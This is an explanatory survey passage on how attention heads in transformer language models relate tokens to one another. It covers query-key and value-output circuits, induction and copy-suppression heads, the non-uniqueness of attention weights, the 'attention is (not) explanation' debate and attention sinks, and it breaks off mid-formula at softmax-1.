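# Describing the relations between tokens in transformer language models

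## How attention connects one token to another

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the dominant architecture for language models. Its characteristic operation is attention, which moves information from one token to another. To explain why a model produced a particular word, researchers therefore often have to explain a relation between tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The earlier "Aunt Sally" plainly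 influenced this prediction, but it is less clear what relation between those tokens the model used, or whether anyone can state it exactly.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones break into pieces. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability", and "1776", which becomes "1" and "776". The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) compares the embedding to a dictionary entry. "Bank" starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, so the model needs the neighbouring words to determine which meaning applies.

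From there on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

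Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that arrives from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after the attention part of the layer has added its output. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately, so information can move between tokens only through attention.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Halfway through the model, the vector at "Sally" may hold much more than the word itself, including the fact that "Aunt" came just before it.

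### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Below, $i$ is the position that receives the information, $j$ is a position it may come from, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their residual vectors.

1. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies $x_j$ by two other learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$.
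2. The dot product of the query and the key is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. It is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.
3. The head divides every score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because they suspected that long vectors give large dot products, which push the next step into a region where training barely progresses. The head also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that a model learning to predict the next word cannot look at it.
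4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
5. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by a last matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

In symbols, the weights and the output are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

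The table of all the weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern. Each row belongs to one reading token.

Suppose the text has three tokens, "Sally", "sad" and "Aunt", and the head is computing its output for "Aunt". If the scores for the three tokens, after the division, are 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. These sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 4 and 0, the weighted sum would be about 8.3, most of it from "Sally". Real values are vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries.

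If the score of "sad" rises to 2 and the other scores stay the same, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. "Sally" loses two fifths of its weight, although neither its key nor its score has changed. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the weights. A token's weight depends on how its score compares with those of the other tokens the head could have read, so a high score produces a large weight only if the other scores are lower.

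Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer. They described joining the heads' results end to end into one long vector, then multiplying it by one large matrix to get the layer's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this equals running each head alone and adding up the outputs, so researchers can speak of a single head's contribution.

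Current models often modify the textbook version of attention. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention in Meta's Llama 3 and multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key according to the tokens' positions. Kamath and colleagues note that the attention score in those models depends partly on position information that the residual stream does not contain.

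### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the head's equations in a way that most later work has adopted. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is central to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and "Aunt" then occurs again. The QK circuit links the second "Aunt" to the earlier one, so that the head attends to the word that followed it, "Sally", and the OV circuit copies that word.

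The result depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Halverson observes that one can transform both matrices without changing this product, for example by applying the same rotation to each. A single entry of a query vector therefore has no fixed meaning on its own.

To examine the OV circuits separately from the QK circuits, Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of a model that has attention layers but no MLPs. The first run records all the attention patterns, and the second is forced to use them. With the patterns frozen, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens become a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV circuits account for all the movement of information between positions. This approach doesn't explain how the model produced the attention patterns.

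The separation also causes errors. In one-layer models of this kind, Elhage and colleagues identified three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind". The QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", and the OV circuit handles "keep" and "mind", but neither handles all three words together. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found these errors, which they call bugs.

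### Features, induction heads and interventions

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that researchers take to stand for one property. Its strength at a token is the projection of the token's vector onto that direction, so a "first name" feature should be strong at "Sally" and close to zero at "visiting". Besides this correlation with the property, Barez and colleagues ask that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour accordingly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model", whereas heads and neurons are parts of the architecture.

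Finding features takes work, because models seem to pack more of them into a vector than it has dimensions, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites a residual vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions $u_f$ from a large dictionary, each with a strength $z_f$, plus an error:

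$$h = \sum_f z_f\, u_f + \mathrm{error}$$

The standard training objective penalises both the size of the error and the total of the strengths, which keeps most of the strengths at zero. The vector at "Sally" might become 4 times "first name" plus 3 times "name of an aunt or uncle" plus a remainder (the numbers are made up). The labels need some care, because a feature can stay inactive on a word that fits its label. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that can stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

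An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer models without MLPs and showed that they depend on a head in the first layer. In the simplest version, for a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a "previous-token head" at "Sally" copies information about "Aunt" from one position back. A later head's query at the second "Aunt" then matches the key at "Sally", because that key now includes the copied information. The later head's OV circuit copies "Sally" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about word order don't help, and the heads still attended as predicted. Kamath and colleagues found a less literal match in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they traced to features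 for names, and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

Luger and colleagues found a looser form of this mechanism in the same model. One head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so there is no literal match. The QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead, and the OV circuit copies the line break, as in literal induction.

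An intervention is a deliberate change to a quantity inside a model, made to see what depends on it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports one on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The paper identifies a set of "relay heads" that bring information to a colon in the prompt. When the researchers blocked those heads from reading the text tokens, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The random heads serve as a control, since damage to any part of a network might change the output.

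### Five meanings of "relation"

The question about "Aunt Sally" now turns out to be several questions, because people use the word "relation" for at least five things:

- the attention weight, such as the 0.79 in the worked example;
- the condition that produced the weight, meaning whatever in the two residual vectors made the score high;
- the information moved, meaning the vector that the OV circuit takes from one position and adds at the other;
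- the causal effect on the output, meaning how far the prediction changes when someone blocks or alters the transfer;
- a linguistic or factual relation, such as subject and verb or city and country, which holds between the words whether or not any model reads them.

An attention weight shows how strongly a head attends from one token to another, but not why. Kamath and colleagues say of their own earlier analysis that "the model attended to 'Sally'" is not a useful explanation, because it leaves out the condition for attending. *HeadVis* describes a case where the two words alone don't reveal the condition. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". An earlier head had written Zambia-related features at that "a", and the later head's key picked them up. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight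 fell from 0.87 to 0.08. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* is motivated by researchers' lack of tools to understand why a model attends to a given token.

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily move much information. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when nothing in the text matches, heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small. They preferred to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, which measures how much the head moves. This product still doesn't establish the causal effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer can start attending to it and compensate. Blocking the first head alone would then understate what the transfer contributes.

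Some heads track grammar and facts. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, an early transformer, in which single heads linked verbs to their direct objects, or nouns to their determiners, with over 75% accuracy. But a head can also attend more strongly where a relation is false than where it is true. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in one country when one was actually in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head they were studying attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities, so high attention did not mean "is a city in".

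Accounts of token relations differ mainly in which of these things they try to capture. Some researchers read relations from the attention weights, and others look for matches between query-side and key-side features. Still others locate the relation in structure already present in the token representations, or write down what a head does as a rule or a short program. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) is the least numerical of these accounts and describes heads only by their abstract functional organisation. Researchers disagree about whether one behaviour allows only one correct description, whether a description holds beyond the examples it came from, whether the single head is the right unit, and whether highly abstract accounts explain anything. These questions all depend on what a precise description would have to specify.

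## What a precise description of a token relation has to specify

"This head links names to titles" sounds like a description of a token relation, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. A description that researchers can check has to answer seven questions:

1. What does the relation connect: token identities, positions, or the contextual states in the residual stream?
2. Under what condition does the head attend?
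3. How strong is the relation, and by which measure?
4. What does the head move?
5. Over which inputs does the claim hold?
6. How much of the head's behaviour remains unexplained?
7. Which intervention would refute the claim?

### The checklist applied to one head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) answers most of these questions for one attention head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the layers below this head predict a second "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the model's score for "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

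The head matches a prediction in the state at "and" with the identity of an earlier token. The words "and" and "love" have no special connection here. Other heads relate positions. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that strongly prefer certain relative positions, such as the token just before. The vectors a head compares are usually mixtures of several words, although a dozen papers listed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) present attention as a link between words.

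The condition needs separate evidence, because different conditions can produce the same attention. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the head might match a word with itself. McDougall and colleagues computed the attention score between every token as a prediction and every token as a key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when they replaced the predictions with ordinary embeddings, which counts against plain word matching.

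Measures of strength can disagree. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) ranked tokens in two ways, by attention weight and by that weight times the length of the value vector. They estimated how many top-ranked tokens every head had to keep for the model's average prediction loss to rise by no more than 5%. On web texts of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-7B needed 85 tokens under the first ranking and 60 under the second. Llama-3-8B needed 16 under both.

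For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten tokens whose scores its OV circuit lowers most. Someone who saw only the attention to "love" would probably guess the opposite, that the head copies the word as an induction head does.

Whether an attention head seems to help or hurt a model's predictions can depend on the inputs used to test it. Earlier researchers found one such head in GPT-2 with a test in which John and Mary visit a shop, Mary hands someone some milk, and the model has to name John as the recipient. The head makes the right answer less likely on these sentences, but it improves the model's predictions on average over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data.

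To find out how much their account leaves unexplained, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how far the model's predictions then diverged from the original ones, and compared this with the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct effect by its average:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole effect replaced}}} = 0.769$$

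The remaining 23.1% has no explanation yet. The account also does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word in a given context.

The account could have failed this deletion test. Kamath and colleagues ran a different kind of test on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the QK circuits of selected heads, and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to predict generic names of aunts. If the model had still answered "Sally", that would have counted against their explanation. A description of such a test should also state what the researchers held fixed. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many selected heads to get the same effect.

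### Numbers that the head's behaviour does not fix

A description can answer all seven questions and still rely on a number that has little to do with what the head does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that if some rewrite of a model's parameters changes an internal quantity but not the model's function, that quantity belongs to the chosen parameters and not to the function.

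The query and key matrices allow many such rewrites. Take any invertible matrix $R$, and replace $W_Q$ by $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $R^{-\top}W_K$, where $R^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $R$. The new score is

$$(RW_Qx_i)^\top(R^{-\top}W_Kx_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top \underbrace{R^\top R^{-\top}}_{\text{identity}} W_K\,x_j = s_{ij}$$

Every score stays the same, and so does everything the head computes from the scores, but the individual queries and keys can change a lot. Suppose a query is (2, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The keys are perpendicular, and their scores are 3 and 1. If $R$ multiplies the first entry by 10, the query becomes (20, 1) and the keys become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The keys now point in nearly opposite directions, but their scores are still 3 and 1.

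Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of parameters that compute the same function. They suggest replacing the angle with a measure that does not depend on the choice of $R$: the average squared change in score, over the queries that actually occur, when one key is substituted for another.

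Rotary position encoding leaves less freedom. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If $T_{j-i}$ is the resulting rotation between positions $i$ and $j$, the score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top T_{j-i} W_K x_j$. The rewrite now puts $R^\top$ to the left of the rotation and $R^{-\top}$ to the right, so they cancel only if

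$$R^\top T_{j-i} = T_{j-i} R^\top \quad \text{at every distance } j-i$$

Yao and colleagues derive that, when all the speeds differ, the matrices that satisfy this are those that rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 128-entry queries, $R$ then has 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 without rotary encoding. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that, apart from negligible exceptions, these are the only rewrites of a head's query and key matrices that preserve the function of rotary attention. The lengths of keys and the angles between them are still arbitrary, because each pair can have its own scale.

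Softmax removes another kind of information. Add an amount $c_i$ to every score in row $i$, where $c_i$ may depend on the reading token but not on the tokens it reads:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c_i}} = \frac{e^{c_i}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c_i}\sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ does not affect the argument. The result matters in models that add learned constant vectors, called biases, to queries and keys. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score has four terms:

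$$s_{ij} = (W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j) + (W_Qx_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

As *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out, the last two terms are equal for every token in the same row, so they cancel and the key bias has no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. They replaced all its key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy on a sentiment test stayed at 96.44%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.07%. In a model with rotary encoding, the key-bias term varies with the distance between the tokens, so it does not cancel.

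The term $b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j)$ depends only on the token that the head may read, and normalisation does not cancel it. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) describes a learned term of this kind as a gate on each token, since it multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by the same factor for every query. Kamath and colleagues found an example in the heads that complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query bias interacts with general name features in the keys, so these heads favour names whatever the reading token contains. A description that lists only matches between the two tokens would omit this preference.

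The weights themselves are a different case, because they are not always recoverable from the output. If two tokens have the same value vector $v$, then $0.9v + 0.1v = 0.1v + 0.9v$, and the two weights can change places without any effect on what the head writes. Brunner and colleagues generalised this to values that all differ. Suppose changes $\delta_j$ to the weights satisfy

$$\sum_j \delta_j\,(W_OW_Vx_j) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

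The first condition preserves the output, and the second keeps the sum of the weights at one. The output vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the number of entries in the value vector, so the two conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ equations. If a text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, these equations always have a nonzero solution. Softmax weights are always positive, so small enough changes don't make any of them negative.

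In the three-token example with values 10, 4 and 0, the weights of "Sally", "sad" and "Aunt" were about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Changing them to 0.83, 0.01 and 0.17 gives the same output, 8.34, although "sad" loses nearly all its weight. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for any text of more than 65 tokens, the weights can be changed without changing the output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and they called the remainder effective attention. It can contain negative numbers, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers an alternative that remains a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the proof covers only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them from queries and keys. With short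 key vectors, a head can produce only a limited range of patterns and may be unable to produce the alternative weights. This weakens the claim that the head could just as well have attended elsewhere. But a change in the weights still need not change the output, so the weights alone aren't enough to determine which tokens mattered. These points all concern a single head and don't yet address comparisons between whole models that solve the same task.

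### Why an attention weight involves more than two tokens

In the worked example, "Sally" lost weight when only the score of "sad" rose. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_{ij}/\sqrt d}$ shows why:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{m\neq j} e^{(s_{im}-s_{ij})/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Every other token that the head could read contributes a term to the sum. The weight of 0.79 for "Sally" as read from "Aunt" therefore depends on all the other tokens in that text. Logicians would call this a relation with many places, one for each token, whereas "is the subject of" has two. The ratio of two weights in the same row is simpler, because it depends only on the difference between their scores.

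A high score can still produce a small weight if there are enough other tokens. If one token's score after the division is 5 and ten others have 0, its weight is 0.94. With a thousand others at 0, its weight is 0.13. Mudarisov and colleagues observed something similar in four models that had to answer a question from one supporting fact. When they kept the fact the same and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text, the total attention on the fact fell to 0.435 times its initial value, averaged across the models. Each background token was less likely than before to outrank a token of the fact, but there were about 110 times as many background tokens. The added text may also have altered the residual vectors, so competition may not explain the whole drop.

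An explanation of an attention weight therefore also has to cover the tokens that received less weight. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their breakdown of scores does not directly explain the attention pattern, and that they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes the other tokens into account by removing contributions to the residual vectors one by one, recomputing the whole row of weights each time, and stopping when the weight in question falls below a threshold. Removing a contribution that raises all the scores equally does not change the weights. Partly for this reason, the resulting circuits are much smaller than those of an earlier method that used only scores. For the test with John and Mary, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 connections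 to 215.

### Precise descriptions and meaningful ones

A head's weight matrices, together with the rules for using them, describe it exactly, but hardly anyone would accept them as an explanation. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer model without MLPs as tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, so that every entry had a plain interpretation. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but the tables contain far too much for one person to keep in mind.

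"The head attends to relevant words" is easy to read, but almost any attention pattern is compatible with it, because only the attention itself determines which words count as relevant. Formal notation does not necessarily fix this. Mudarisov and colleagues define a set of useful tokens for each reading position and suppose that attention ranks most of them near the top. Since nobody can observe which tokens belong to the set, their experiments do not test the hypothesis directly, as they acknowledge.

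What makes a precise description meaningful depends partly on its purpose. Three requirements are that a person can understand it, that it predicts what the attention head will do on new texts, and that someone can use it to change the model's behaviour as intended. The weight matrices predict the head's behaviour perfectly, but a person cannot understand them.

Franco and colleagues tested readability and prediction together. A language model wrote a short description of each internal signal, based on token pairs where that signal was strong. A judge model then used the description to tell such pairs from random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if its description let the judge do better than chance, which is a lenient standard. 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small met it, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

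Kamath and colleagues controlled how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small). The model normally completes it with "grand" (big), but when they weakened the "opposite" features on the query side, it began to produce synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple model describes a complex one, builds on interventions like this.

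Researchers can control a model's behavior without settling how to describe what the model represents. Yao and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues extracted one vector connected with a model's refusal of requests. Adding the vector to the model's internal states and removing its direction from them both controlled refusal, which Arditi and colleagues took as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removal depends only on its direction, so the two interventions support different claims about what the model represents.

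## The view that attention weights show the relations

The simplest way to describe token relations is to read them off the attention pattern. On this view, a head relates "Aunt" to "Sally" if it gives "Sally" a large weight. This is a good place to start because information moves between positions only through attention, and the weight is one of the numbers the model multiplies by when it moves that information. Anyone can record the weight without training a second network or labelling features. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention naturally interpretable for this reason. Researchers can also compare the weights with something outside the model, such as the grammar of a sentence.

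### Heads that follow grammar

Clark and colleagues tested all 144 attention heads of BERT on newspaper sentences annotated for dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on, as an object depends on its verb. They took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special marker tokens. Because many grammatical relations hold between neighbouring words, they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

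| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Word order alone can hardly explain the result on direct objects, where the head is right more than twice as often as the rule. For nouns that modify nouns, the head barely improves on the rule. No single head covers grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all dependencies, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

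The heads identify dependencies much better together than individually. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find dependencies from the attention weights of all the heads plus ordinary word embeddings, and it got 77% right. A classifier with embeddings and distances but no attention got 58%. The classifier got only 30% when the attention came from a BERT with random weights above its embeddings, so most of the grammatical information must come from BERT's training.

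These accuracies count only the words that have the relation being tested. A head that attended from every noun to a nearby verb might score well on direct objects without distinguishing them from other nouns. Clark and colleagues address this with examples, in which words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token that marks the end of a passage.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) found similar heads in translation models, in the part that reads the source sentence. The paper called a head syntactic if it identified a relation at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. In an English–Russian model, one head correctly linked verbs to their direct objects in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for the baseline. For adjectives and their nouns, the baseline was nearly as accurate as the best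 head.

They also tested whether the model needed such heads. They put a gate on each head and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which shut off heads the model could do without. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the source-reading part lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on which the full model scored about 29.6. The heads with positional and syntactic roles were the last to be shut off. This is better evidence that the model needs these heads than their resemblance to grammar, but it also means that most of the attention patterns in that part of the model made little difference to the translations. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites the findings that some heads are specialised and that many can be removed with little loss, and offers a theory that predicts both.

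GPT-2 Small gave a more mixed picture. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used all the weights and not just the largest in each row. Their measure is the share of a head's attention that falls on pairs of words in a dependency relation:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum A_{ij}\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum A_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathrm{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if one of the two tokens depends on the other and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all pairs in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The best head scored 0.42. But this head attends to the previous token whatever the sentence contains, and neighbouring tokens in these sentences are in a dependency relation 42% of the time. Without that comparison, a head that uses only position would have seemed to be the best in GPT-2 at identifying dependencies.

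Other heads in GPT-2 seem to depend on content. Vig and Belinkov looked for the sentences with the largest single attention weights in each head and found one head that links the letters of an acronym to the phrase they abbreviate. Because they selected for large weights, these examples don't show what the head does on ordinary text. They also noted that most heads captured several types of pattern.

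### Whether weights explain a prediction

A head's attention weights can match grammatical relations without explaining why the model gave a particular answer. In the late 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations of a model's answers, usually by highlighting the heavily weighted words in a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on classifiers built from recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running state. Their main model read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, identifying diagnoses from hospital notes, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

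They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. The attention weights agreed only weakly with both measures. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average correlation across datasets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. The two other measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

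Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, even where one word had held a large share of the total. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. In one exception, when the model recognised diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words were decisive.

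Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the model predicted only one number for each, so it was easy to find other weights that gave the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

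They ran four tests on the binary classification tasks. The first forced the attention layer to weight all words equally. On one set of news articles, the model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Being able to shuffle the attention weights proves little if the model barely needs attention, so they dropped both news datasets. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

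They next trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. The weights were fairly stable on short film-review sentences.

The third test used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. The recurrent model's weights therefore contain information about which words matter, and this information is useful outside that model.

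For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights differ from the original's. On film reviews, one such model had quite different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902. But it was harder to change the weights this way than one text at a time, and the simpler network usually performed poorly with the new weights. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ more strongly. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the only faithful one.

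Neither paper tested a transformer, but the correlations are probably weak there too, because the cause that Jain and Wallace suspect also applies to transformers. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Above its first layer, a transformer also works with vectors that mix information from several words.

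The results on altered weights apply less directly to transformers. The recurrent classifiers use one set of weights to compute one average, and they base the prediction on that average. A transformer has many heads, whose outputs are vectors that later layers use in different ways. Replacing the weights of one head might affect the prediction less than in the classifiers, because the other heads remain, but replacing the weights of all the heads could affect it much more. The proof that a head's weights are not unique on long texts applies to transformers, but it does not show how often a trained model would produce the alternative weights.

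Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that their own aim was different. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, so a head that tracks the objects of verbs was worth finding even if BERT did not use it for a particular prediction.

### Attention sinks

Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token from their analysis of GPT-2 because that token received 57% of the attention on average, and over 97% in some heads, whatever it was. Researchers now call a token that attracts this much attention from many positions an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues introduced the name while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens of a long text. The model's predictions collapsed when the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored its performance.

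Sinks are very common in large models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the share was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The first token in these models is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, which has no meaning of its own.

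One cause is that softmax weights have to sum to one, even when a head finds nothing relevant and gives every token a low score. A variant called softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

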